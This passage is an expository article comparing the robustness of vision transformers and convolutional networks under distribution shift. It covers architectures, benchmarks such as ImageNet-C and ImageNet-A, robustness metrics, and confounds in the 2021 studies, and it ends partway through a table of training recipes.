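# Self-attention and the robustness of vision transformers under distribution shift

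## Vision transformers, convolutional networks and the claim that one is more robust

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into square patches and passing these through transformer blocks, a design borrowed from language processing. A convolutional network (CNN) is an older design whose layers apply the same small filters at every position in the image. Both lose accuracy under distribution shift, when the test images differ systematically from the training images. For example, the test images may be photographs taken in fog, or drawings of objects that appear only as photographs in the training set. In 2021 several research groups reported that ViTs lose less accuracy than CNNs under such shifts, and some of them credited self-attention, the operation that distinguishes a transformer block. The 2021 comparisons mainly test whether ViTs have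 this advantage, not whether self-attention causes it, and even on the first question the results are less uniform than the papers' summaries suggest.

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes with about 1.28 million training images. Clean accuracy means accuracy on held-out photographs of the same kind. The robustness test sets mostly reuse ImageNet's classes, but with altered or unusual pictures.

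### The convolutional network

A convolutional layer computes, at each position, a weighted sum over a small window, often three pixels by three. The weights are the same at every position and stay fixed after training. This design builds in the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern should be treated the same way wherever it appears. The small window also limits how far information travels in one layer. A unit's receptive field, the region of the input image that can influence it, is a small square after the first layer and grows only as more layers are added.

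The convolutional side of most of these comparisons is a residual network, or ResNet. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, designed it to cure a fault of very deep networks, which ended training with higher error than shallower ones. In their ImageNet tests a plain network of 34 layers misclassified 28.54% of the validation images, against 27.94% for a plain network of 18 layers. Their remedy was a shortcut that carries a block's input past its layers and adds it to their output, so that the block computes

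$$y = F(x) + x$$

and the layers inside F have only a correction to learn. With shortcuts the 34-layer error fell to 25.03%.

In ResNet-50, the 50-layer version, F consists of three convolutions: a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels (the values stored at each position), a 3×3 convolution, and a 1×1 convolution that restores the original number. Running the 3×3 convolution on fewer channels saves computation, as *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) notes. Only the 3×3 convolution moves information between positions. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using statistics from a batch of images, follows each convolution, and the nonlinearity is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Sixteen such blocks reduce the image from a grid of 56×56 positions to one of 7×7, and an average over that last grid feeds the classifier.

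### The vision transformer

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer to images with as few changes as possible. Cutting an image of height H and width W into patches of side P gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224×224 image with 16×16 patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, or tokens. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The first layer, called the patchify stem, turns these values into a vector representing the patch with a single linear projection. The model adds a learned position embedding to each vector, since nothing else would record where the patch came from, and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The classifier takes only the final class token as input.

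Self-attention then updates every vector with a weighted average over all of them. Three learned linear maps turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Stacking these as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, and writing d for the length of a query or key, the operation is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of tokens, the dot product of one token's query with another's key. The softmax turns each row of scores, after division by √d, into positive weights that sum to one. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, suggests that without this division the dot products of long vectors would grow large and push the softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish, which would stall learning.

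Suppose an image has only three patches, and the scaled scores of one patch's query against the three keys are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the output for that patch is 0.67 times the first value vector, plus 0.24 times the second, plus 0.09 times the third. If the three scores were equal, each weight would be one third and attention would simply average the value vectors. A ViT runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel in each block and combines their outputs with another linear map.

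The attention weights in this example depend on the image, whereas a convolution's weights do not. Even in the first block, attention can draw information from any patch, though a trained model need not use that full range. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured the average distance over which each head gathers information. In the lowest layers, some heads covered most of the image, while others stayed local, much as early convolutions do.

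Besides attention, each ViT block contains a feed-forward network that processes every token separately. This network has two linear layers with a GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, between them. LayerNorm comes before both the attention and the feed-forward network, and rescales each token's vector using that vector's own mean and spread. A residual connection runs around each of the two, as in a ResNet. The base-sized ViT with 16-pixel patches and ResNet-50 differ as follows.

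| Part | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | one linear projection of non-overlapping 16×16 patches | 7×7 convolution with overlapping windows, then max pooling |
| Token mixer (passes information between positions) | self-attention over all patches | 3×3 convolution |
| Processing within a position | two-layer feed-forward network | 1×1 convolutions |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | batch normalisation |
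| Nonlinearity | GELU | ReLU |
| Grid of positions | 14×14 throughout | 56×56, shrinking to 7×7 |
| Input to the classifier | class token | average over the last grid |
| Parameters | 86 million | about 25 million |

Replacing a ResNet-50 with a ViT changes every row of this table at once, and usually the training recipe too (optimiser, learning-rate schedule, number of epochs, augmentation and regularisation). A difference in robustness between the two models is therefore not by itself evidence about the effect of the token mixer.

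### Kinds of distribution shift

*Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorts shifts by the visual cues they leave intact. Background shifts change the surroundings but not the object. The paper tests them with ImageNet-9, which recombines foregrounds and backgrounds from different pictures. Corruption shifts, such as noise, blur, snow or heavy compression, disturb the pixels but keep texture and shape. ImageNet-C applies 15 such corruptions at five levels of severity. Texture shifts replace the object's surface but keep its outline. Stylized-ImageNet does this by repainting photographs in the style of randomly chosen paintings, and the Cue Conflict Stimuli give an object of one class the texture of another. Style shifts may change even the outline, leaving only the arrangement of the parts. The paper tests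 them with ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, embroidery and other renditions, and DomainNet, which includes clip art and sketches.

The scheme is useful because a model may do well on one kind of shift and badly on another, which an average over benchmarks hides. It does not cover ImageNet-A or adversarial perturbations. ImageNet-A, used in two of the three 2021 comparisons described below, consists of unaltered photographs that its makers kept because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Such choices in building a benchmark can bias a comparison, which is a separate problem. Adversarial perturbations are tiny changes that an attacker computes against a particular model, and robustness to them does not necessarily come with robustness to fog or sketches.

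### The claim of 2021

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, compared ViTs of 86 to 632 million parameters with ResNets of 23 to 965 million. They varied the pretraining data, the images a model learns from before it is adapted to the task. They pretrained one group of models on ImageNet alone, another on ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times larger, and a third on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of some 300 million images. All were then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The two models below are fairly close in size. ViT-L/16, the large ViT with 16-pixel patches, has 307 million parameters, and ResNet-101x3, with 101 layers and three times the usual channels, has 401 million. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

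| Pretraining data | Model | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ViT-L/16 | 76.5 | 49.3 | 17.9 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101x3 | 80.3 | 53.4 | 24.5 | 9.1 |
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-L/16 | 85.1 | 70.0 | 40.6 | 28.1 |
| ImageNet-21k | ResNet-101x3 | 84.5 | 63.1 | 35.9 | 25.0 |
| JFT-300M | ViT-L/16 | 87.1 | 76.1 | 65.3 | 44.0 |
| JFT-300M | ResNet-101x3 | 86.3 | 69.2 | 62.6 | 40.2 |

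When trained on ImageNet alone, the ViT is less robust on every test and less accurate on clean images. After pretraining on either of the larger datasets, it leads on all of these measures. The best evidence that the ViT is more robust is the ImageNet-C result in the ImageNet-21k group. The two models differ there by 0.6 points on clean images and by 7 points on corrupted ones, so better classification in general explains little of the ViT's lead.

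But even among models trained on the same data, which one is more robust depends on the pair compared and the kind of shift. Bhojanapalli and colleagues wrote that ViTs trained only on ImageNet were less robust than ResNets of comparable size. Yet their own ViT-B/16, with 86 million parameters, reached 52.2% on ImageNet-C, while the next smaller and next larger ResNets, with 45 million and 207 million parameters, reached 50.2% and 51.1%. Both ResNets had higher clean accuracy, though one only slightly, and both beat the same ViT on ImageNet-R.

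They explained the role of data in the same way that Dosovitskiy and colleagues had explained it for clean accuracy. The assumptions built into convolution help when images are few, and a ViT with enough images can learn the relevant patterns without them. They did not single out attention as the source of robustness. The closest they came was to block attention between distant patches in trained models, whose accuracy declined only gradually. That test used clean images, so it provides little evidence about shifted ones.

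Paul and Chen (2021) made a bolder claim in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*. They concluded from six ImageNet-derived test sets that ViTs are inherently more robust. Their convolutional models were the Big Transfer (BiT) networks, which are enlarged ResNets with a different normalisation, and both families were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. On ImageNet-C they reported mean corruption error, which averages error rates over corruptions and severities after scaling by the errors of an older network. Lower is better. ViT-L/16 scored 45.5, BiT-101x3 scored 58.3 and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.7. But the same table lists a score of 28.3 for Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained with an elaborate procedure and much more data. The ViT's 13-point lead over BiT looks less decisive as evidence about architecture, because a convolutional network trained differently beat the ViT by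 17 points.

Paul and Chen's most striking number needs correcting. They wrote that ViT-L/16, which scored 28.1% on ImageNet-A, was 4.3 times as accurate as a comparable BiT, which they identified as the 101x3 model. But the differences listed in their appendix imply that BiT-101x3 scored 10.4%, which makes the ratio 2.7. The factor of 4.3 fits the much smaller 101x1 model, which scored 6.4% and has 45 million parameters to the ViT's 305 million. Bhojanapalli and colleagues, however, reported 25.0% for what appears to be the same 101x3 network, which would almost eliminate the ViT's advantage. The two papers' ViT scores differ by only a few hundredths of a point, so the discrepancy is in the BiT scores, and neither paper explains it.

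Results on the other test sets are also mixed. On ImageNet-9, the ViT was more accurate than BiT with every background, but replacing a background from the correct class with a random one lowered its accuracy by 6.8 points, compared with 4.6 points for BiT. On a harder version of the test, which checks whether changing the background can mislead the model, the ViT scored 20.0%, above BiT's 3.8% but below the 22.3% of an ordinary ResNet-50. On ImageNet-C's three kinds of noise at the highest severity, ViT-B/16 did worse than BiT-101x1, which is half its size.

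Paul and Chen attributed the ViT's results mainly to better pretraining and self-attention. In a direct comparison, pretraining the same ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet raised its accuracy from 8.6% to 21.7% on ImageNet-A and from 28.2% to 41.8% on ImageNet-R. Both versions use the same attention mechanism, so these gains of about 13 points must come from the data and any other changes in training that accompanied it.

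The case for attention is more indirect. Paul and Chen compared several convolutional networks containing attention-like modules with a plain ResNet-50 and found improvements in most cases, though they acknowledged that the training configurations differed. One of these networks, an EfficientNetV2 with modules that feed image-wide context back into each position, reached 7.4% on ImageNet-A and 32.7% on ImageNet-R. A small ViT with more parameters, also trained on ImageNet alone, reached 6.4% and 26.1%. If anything, the comparison favours some access to global context, which a convolutional network can also have. Paul and Chen also masked random squares of the image, an idea that Naseer and colleagues pursued much further the same year. At the highest masking factor, 50%, ViT-L/16 fell from 83% to 60.4% and BiT-101x3 from 79% to 52%. The ViT lost less accuracy, but these models also differ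 in many respects. Paul and Chen pointed out that the ViTs used dropout and the Adam optimiser, while the BiT models used stochastic gradient descent without dropout.

Zhang and colleagues removed part of this difficulty by training on ImageNet alone and comparing BiT with DeiT, a family of ViTs whose training recipe suits smaller datasets. DeiT-S/16 has 22 million parameters and their BiT has 23 million. Under most kinds of shift, ViTs of equal or smaller size were more accurate than BiT by over five points. When Zhang and colleagues retrained BiT with DeiT's data augmentation, its accuracy on corrupted images rose by about four points. Most of the ViTs were still more accurate, and Zhang and colleagues attributed the remaining gap at least partly to architecture. That inference is a little hasty, because the DeiT models had trained for 300 epochs with the AdamW optimiser and the retrained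 BiT for 90 epochs with stochastic gradient descent. On ImageNet-R, the drop from clean to shifted accuracy was about the same for both families, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that ViTs have no particular advantage in generalising from photographs to artistic renditions.

### What is in dispute

The first point of disagreement is whether a vision transformer is more robust than a convolutional network of the same size, trained with the same recipe and data. None of the three studies matched all of these factors, and Bai and colleagues set out later in 2021 to make a stricter comparison. If transformers keep an advantage when the factors are matched, the next question is which part of their design produces it. Otherwise, the apparent advantage must come from the factors the comparisons left unmatched. The advantage could also hold for some shifts, such as corruptions, but not for others,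 such as drawings.

Several explanations attribute the claimed robustness of ViTs to attention, either directly or through a property that attention is supposed to produce. A global receptive field would let a model use distant patches when part of the object is hidden or damaged. A stronger shape bias (a tendency to classify by outline when outline and texture point to different classes) would protect a model against shifts that mainly alter surfaces. Because attention takes averages, it may smooth away noise that varies from patch to patch. It may also group the patches that belong to one object and so keep the background from affecting them. Finally, the output of a ViT may be less sensitive to small changes in the input, especially high-frequency ones.

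Other explanations for the transformers' lead in robustness don't involve attention. The patchify stem, LayerNorm, GELU or the layout of the block could be responsible, in which case a convolutional network that adopted them would gain the same robustness. Size could be responsible, since larger models tend to be more robust in both families. The lead could also come from heavier augmentation, longer schedules or a different optimiser in training. The pretraining data may already contain sketches, odd backgrounds and poor photographs, so that images that are shifted relative to ImageNet are familiar to the model.

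## Choosing what to compare and how to score it

The 2021 comparisons used different test sets, scores and convolutional baselines, and each of these choices can favour one architecture. The clearest case is ImageNet-A, whose makers used a ResNet to pick the images. Even on a neutral test set, accuracy can mislead when the models are not equally accurate on clean images.

### How researchers built the test sets

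Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by applying software distortions to the ImageNet validation photographs. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Counting each severity level separately, there are 75 altered versions of the validation set. The protocol discourages training on the test corruptions but allows training on other distortions, so two models can differ greatly in how well their training prepared them for the test.

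Stylized-ImageNet also alters existing photographs. According to *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model* (Rahman and Lee, 2023), it repaints them using AdaIN, which adjusts the statistics of a photograph's features to match those of another picture.

The other sets consist of newly collected images. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch to test whether a network recognises an object's structure or relies on local colour and texture. The set has 50 black-and-white sketches for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

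ImageNet-R covers a wider range of styles. ImageNet's annotators were told to collect only photographs, but Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, deliberately collected non-photographic renditions. They searched mainly Flickr with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon", had crowd workers pick out the correct results, and had graduate students check what remained. The set has 30,000 images, and they chose its 200 classes partly because renditions of them were easy to find. They also added the line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so good results on both sets are not independent evidence.

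ImageNet-V2 is the mildest shift of the group. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) repeated ImageNet's own collection procedure to obtain new test photographs. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) describes the dataset's three versions, which differ in selection frequency, the fraction of crowd workers who selected an image for its target class. MatchedFrequency imitates the selection frequencies of the original validation set, Threshold0.7 requires a frequency of at least 0.7, and TopImages takes the images with the highest frequencies. Selection frequency strongly affects accuracy, so scores on different versions are not comparable.

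Models lost 11 to 14% on ImageNet-V2, but Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues cite a later estimate that the drop falls to 3.6% after correcting a statistical bias in how the dataset was built. The bias came from noisy estimates of selection frequency. It affects the apparent size of the shift, but there is no obvious reason it would favour transformers or convolutional networks.

### ImageNet-A and its ResNet filter

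Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, started with photographs labelled by users of iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites, and limited them to 200 ImageNet classes. They ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each photograph. One network had extra training on the 200 classes; for the other, they ignored the outputs for the remaining 800. They discarded a photograph if the networks classified any crop correctly, or if either gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then kept at most 15 photographs for each kind of confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx, and chose clear images by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the ResNet filter, 1,452 remained after the limit on confusions, and 80 entered the final set of 7,500 images.

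This procedure keeps both photographs that are hard for any classifier and photographs that are hard mainly for a ResNet-50. Suppose a ResNet and a ViT each classify 60 of 100 photographs correctly, and both are right on 45 of them. Removing the 60 that the ResNet gets right leaves 40. The ResNet now scores zero, while the ViT is right on 15 of the 40, or 37.5%. The two models were equally accurate before filtering, so the whole difference comes from the choice of filter.

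The handicap extends beyond the two networks used for the filtering. A ResNet-50 that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch reached only 2.17% accuracy on ImageNet-A, whereas ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal photographs of the same classes. DeiT-small, a transformer about as large as a ResNet-50, reached 19.0%. But replacing the ResNet-50's blocks with a newer design, Res2Net, raised its accuracy to 14.6%, which cuts the transformer's lead from about 17 points to 4.4. DeiT also trains with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Mixup alone had raised the ordinary ResNet-50 to 6.6%, and the researchers acknowledged that it might explain DeiT's lead over Res2Net. ImageNet-A is therefore poor evidence for comparing a ViT with a ResNet-50, and only somewhat better for comparing a ViT with other ResNet variants.

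The filter also distorts the relation between clean and shifted accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models and found that this relation bends sharply on ImageNet-A at the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50. Models less accurate than that scored close to chance, while for more accurate models each extra point of clean accuracy brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. After ImageNet-21k pretraining, Bhojanapalli and colleagues' ViT-L/16 led ResNet-101x3 by 0.6 points on clean images and 3.1 points on ImageNet-A. At the rate Taori and colleagues found, the clean lead could account for all of the ImageNet-A lead, though this calculation is rough because they measured clean accuracy only on ImageNet-A's 200 classes.

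### Whether the tests are still out of distribution

A test set is out of distribution only relative to particular training data. ImageNet-C was a reasonable test of unfamiliar conditions for models trained on ImageNet's curated photographs, but many current models are trained on enormous web collections such as LAION. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that noisy, blurred and compressed pictures resembling those of ImageNet-C are easy to find in LAION, and cites evidence that LAION also overlaps with test sets of unusual styles. A web-trained model may therefore score well because it has seen similar distortions in training rather than because it can cope with new ones.

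Their replacement benchmark, LAION-C, uses six distortions too artificial to be common on the web:

- Mosaic rebuilds the image from small pictures of similar colour.
- Glitched displaces horizontal segments and colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as bent line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping figures.
- Stickers covers it with patches of other images.
- Luminance Checkerboard changes the brightness of the cells of a grid in a checkerboard pattern.

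Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five intensity levels to 273 photographs in each of 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair, producing about 131,000 test images.

LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C, as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the distributions of a network's features on two collections of images. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also score much lower on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence that its distortions are unfamiliar, since a familiar distortion can also make an object hard to recognise. Among nine models pretrained on a large LAION collection, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 27% on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10% on other common robustness sets. LAION-C can therefore separate models that score similarly on the older sets.

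The newest models can cope with unfamiliar distortions. Li and colleagues tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best models equalled or exceeded the best of them. The researchers set the highest distortion intensities at the point where either people or a ViT-B performed at chance. This is far milder than ImageNet-A's filter, which selects images that a model gets wrong, because it only adjusts the strength of a distortion. Still, where the ViT-B's performance set the level, the hardest images may be harder for ViTs than for other models.

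### Mean corruption error

For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed a score that accounts for some corruptions being harder than others. Let $E_{s,c}^{f}$ be the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. They add up the model's errors over the five severities and divide by the corresponding sum for AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_{c}^{f}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

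The mean corruption error (mCE), which Paul and Chen reported for their models, is the average of this quantity over the 15 corruptions, usually multiplied by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. A ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 means that its error rates average 76.7% of AlexNet's across the corruptions, not that it misclassifies 76.7% of corrupted images.

A model can lower its mCE just by classifying all images better, including clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a second score, the relative mCE, which first subtracts each network's clean error from its errors on corrupted images. As an invented example, suppose that AlexNet's error rates on some corruption are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, and a newer network's are 30, 40, 50, 65 and 80%. The newer network's corruption error is the ratio of the sums, 265/350, or 76%. For the clean errors, we can use real figures, 43.5% for AlexNet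 and 23.9% for a ResNet-50 as the newer network. Subtracting these from each of the five error rates changes the ratio to 145.5/132.5, or 110%. The newer network makes fewer errors on corrupted images, but corruption raises its error rate more than it raises AlexNet's.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the benchmark paper, concluded that higher overall accuracy explained most of the improvement in robustness from AlexNet to ResNet.

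### Why accuracy under shift is not enough

Taori and colleagues use two models to illustrate the difficulty. One model's accuracy falls from 80% on clean images to 75% on shifted ones, and the other's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is the better model to deploy on shifted images because it is still more accurate there. But it loses 14 points while the first loses 5, so the first is more interesting for studying whether an architecture resists shift.

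Clean accuracy matters because it closely predicts shifted accuracy on many test sets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted the two accuracies against each other for more than 3,000 models, on axes stretched near 0 and 100%. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, changing a model's size, regularisation, length of training or number of training images moved it along the line but not off it, as long as the images were of the same kind.

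The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found a much weaker relation for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images. On tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data, models with 95% clean accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with higher clean accuracy do worse under shift. A study that adjusts for clean accuracy should therefore first check that a line fits the models' accuracies on its test set, especially for noise, where claims about attention are common.

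### Effective robustness as a residual and as a ratio

Where a line does fit, it supplies a baseline. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as the model's shifted accuracy minus the shifted accuracy that the baseline predicts from its clean accuracy:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}(f)\big)$$

To find the function β, they take only standard models, trained on ImageNet alone and without any measure to improve robustness. They transform both accuracies with the logit,

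$$\mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and fit a straight line to the transformed values. The predicted value then goes back through the inverse transformation, so that ρ is in percentage points. A positive ρ means that the model lies above the line.

Other studies use the same name for a ratio. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, divides shifted accuracy by clean accuracy, which gives the fraction of a model's accuracy that survives the shift. The two definitions can rank models in opposite orders. In the following invented example, the baseline is

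$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{shifted})=\mathrm{logit}(\text{clean})-1$$

Model A classifies 70% of clean images correctly, so its odds of being right are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. Subtracting 1 from the logarithm of the odds divides the odds by 2.718, which leaves 0.858. Odds of 0.858 correspond to an accuracy of 0.858/1.858, or 46.2%. Model A reaches 48% on shifted images, so it is 1.8 points above the line. The same steps give a predicted accuracy of 59.5% for Model B, which has 80% clean accuracy.

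| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 70% | 80% |
| Shifted accuracy predicted by the line | 46.2% | 59.5% |
| Actual shifted accuracy | 48% | 58% |
| Drop from clean to shifted | 22 points | 22 points |
| Effective robustness as a residual | +1.8 points | −1.5 points |
| Effective robustness as a ratio | 0.686 | 0.725 |

Model B has the higher shifted accuracy and the higher ratio, Model A has the higher residual, and the drops are equal. B's ratio is higher because the ratio rises along the baseline, from 0.660 at 70% clean accuracy to 0.744 at 80%. A model with ordinary robustness can therefore improve its ratio just by becoming more accurate on clean images. The residual is the better measure for comparing architectures of unequal accuracy, provided the baseline fits.

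Ponnock states that his definition differs from the usual one. He found that the ratio rose with longer training, which would suggest that robustness develops later than accuracy, but the trend was negative when he recomputed it with residuals. The two definitions agree when models have the same clean accuracy, because both then rank them by shifted accuracy. Comparing models at equal clean accuracy is therefore safer than relying on either formula.

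The choice of score can change the conclusion drawn about a real model. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues added CBAM to a ResNet-50. This module reweights the channels and positions of a convolutional network's features, and they count it as a form of self-attention, although it is not the patch-to-patch attention of a ViT. The error fell from 63.9% to 63.2% on the renditions in ImageNet-R and from 7.9% to 7.0% on ordinary photographs of the same classes. The ImageNet-R error alone suggests a small gain in robustness, but the gap between the two errors widened by a negligible 0.2 points, from 56.0 to 56.2. At least in this test, the module improved classification a little but did not improve robustness to renditions.

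Effective robustness on one test set is also a poor guide to effective robustness on another. Among models outside the baseline, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between effective robustness on image corruptions and on ImageNet-V2. For ImageNet-R, the correlation was higher, at 0.76, among models with robustness measures other than adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the network).

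### What changes when a ViT replaces a ResNet

Correcting for clean accuracy removes only one source of confusion. Each of the other differences between a ResNet and a ViT can affect accuracy on clean images, on shifted images, or on both:

```
                ┌── stem ─────────────────────────────┐
                ├── token mixer ──────────────────────┤
                ├── normalisation, nonlinearity,      │
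ResNet or ViT ──┤   block layout ─────────────────────┼──> clean and
                ├── size ─────────────────────────────┤    shifted
                ├── training recipe ──────────────────┤    accuracy
                └── pretraining data ─────────────────┘
```

A study that matches model size, training recipe and data can test whether the ViT design as a whole is more robust. To test the effect of attention itself, it must also keep the stem and the rest of the block the same.

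The training recipe can move a model far off the baseline without any change in architecture. Taori and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet-50 has 76.1% accuracy on clean images and averages 41.6% on corrupted ones. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix augmentation has 75.8% and 58.3%. This gain of almost 17 points under corruption, at nearly equal clean accuracy, is more than twice the 7-point lead on ImageNet-C that Bhojanapalli and colleagues reported for ViT-L/16 after ImageNet-21k pretraining, though the comparison is rough because the sets of corruptions are not identical. If only the transformer in a comparison had received such augmentation, the whole gain would appear as effective robustness of the transformer.

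The choice of convolutional network matters for the same reason. In Taori and colleagues' tests, BiT-101x3, one of Paul and Chen's convolutional models, lies 1.35 points below the baseline on ImageNet-V2, despite having more training data than the baseline models. It averages 63.4% on corrupted images, while EfficientNet-B6, another convolutional network, averages 68.7% with nearly the same clean accuracy (84.8%). The EfficientNet was trained partly on adversarially altered images. As with Noisy Student, outperforming BiT does not show that a model outperforms convolutional networks in general.

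Testing more models does not separate the effect of architecture from the effects of size and training recipe. Rahman and Lee criticised earlier work for comparing a ResNet-50 with the much larger ViT-B, and for using different recipes. Their own study covers 58 models, but they retrained only some of them under a common recipe and used published weights for the rest. EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, has the highest score on ImageNet-Sketch, while attention-based models lead on ImageNet-A. These results make it hard to claim that transformers score highest on every benchmark, but they cannot show which part of a model is responsible, because recipe and size still vary along with architecture.

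### What the competing explanations predict

The explanations predict different results when a researcher changes one element and keeps the others constant. In the table, "lead" means the ViT's advantage over a convolutional network on shifted images at equal clean accuracy, and the other entries concern the ViT's own robustness. Each row assumes that the explanation accounts for the whole lead.

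| Explanation | Match size and recipe | Replace attention, keep the rest | Limit attention to nearby patches | Raise shape bias by training | Hold pretraining data fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global receptive field | Lead remains | Robustness falls, unless the new mixer is also global | Robustness falls | No particular change | Lead remains |
| Shape bias produced by attention | Lead remains | Robustness falls if shape bias falls | Robustness falls if shape bias falls | Robustness rises, in convolutional networks too | Lead remains |
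| Smoothing, grouping or low sensitivity produced by attention | Lead remains | Robustness falls, unless the new mixer has the same property | Little change if nearby patches suffice | No particular change | Lead remains |
| Stem, normalisation, nonlinearity or block layout | Lead remains | Little change | Little change | No particular change | Lead remains |
| Size or training recipe | Lead disappears | Little change | Little change | No change, unless the new training also alters other habits of the model | Lead remains if size or recipe still differs |
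| Pretraining data | Lead remains if the data still differ | Little change | Little change | No particular change | Lead disappears |

Matching models on size, training recipe and data cannot by itself isolate the effect of attention, because under four of the six explanations, transformers would keep their lead in robustness. Replacing attention with another mixer separates the effect of the stem and block layout from the explanations that depend on attention. But if robustness survives the replacement, the new mixer may share the property that mattered, such as a global receptive field or an averaging effect. If robustness falls, clean accuracy may have fallen too, so the researcher has to compare the new model with others of the same clean accuracy before attributing the drop to the loss of attention.

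Several explanations may each account for part of the transformers' lead. Matching the training recipe would then shrink the lead without removing it, and the size of the remaining lead would matter more than whether one exists. The explanation may also differ from one shift to another. For instance, the lead might come from shape bias on Stylized-ImageNet and from smoothing on the noise corruptions of ImageNet-C.

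## Matching model size and training recipe

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) compared DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million parameters, with a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, using increasingly similar recipes. The two models reached almost the same clean accuracy, 76.8% and 76.9%. Even after the researchers had looked for the ResNet's best recipe, DeiT-S was more accurate on all three of their sets of shifted images. This is good evidence that something in the transformer's design makes it more robust, but much weaker evidence that attention does, because the two models still differ in every part of their architecture.

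### Aligning the recipe in steps

The ResNet started with its usual recipe: stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a learning rate cut tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 90, and no regularisation except weight decay. DeiT-S used the AdamW optimiser, which adapts the step size to each parameter, and a learning rate that falls along a cosine curve. It also used three kinds of augmentation: Mixup, RandAug (randomly chosen image operations) and CutMix (pasting a rectangle of one image into another). DeiT normally trains for 300 epochs with further regularisation, which Bai and colleagues removed because it would have been too strong for a short run.

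They then changed the ResNet's schedule, optimiser and augmentation in turn. The figures are percentages, and higher is better except for ImageNet-C, where they are errors.

| Model and recipe | Clean | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-A | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9 | 57.9 | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, SGD, cosine schedule | 77.4 | 56.9 | 3.3 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50, AdamW, cosine schedule | 76.4 | 59.3 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
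| ResNet-50, SGD, cosine, all three augmentations | 76.4 | 54.0 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| ResNet-50, SGD, cosine, RandAug and Mixup | 75.7 | 52.3 | 6.3 | 10.8 |
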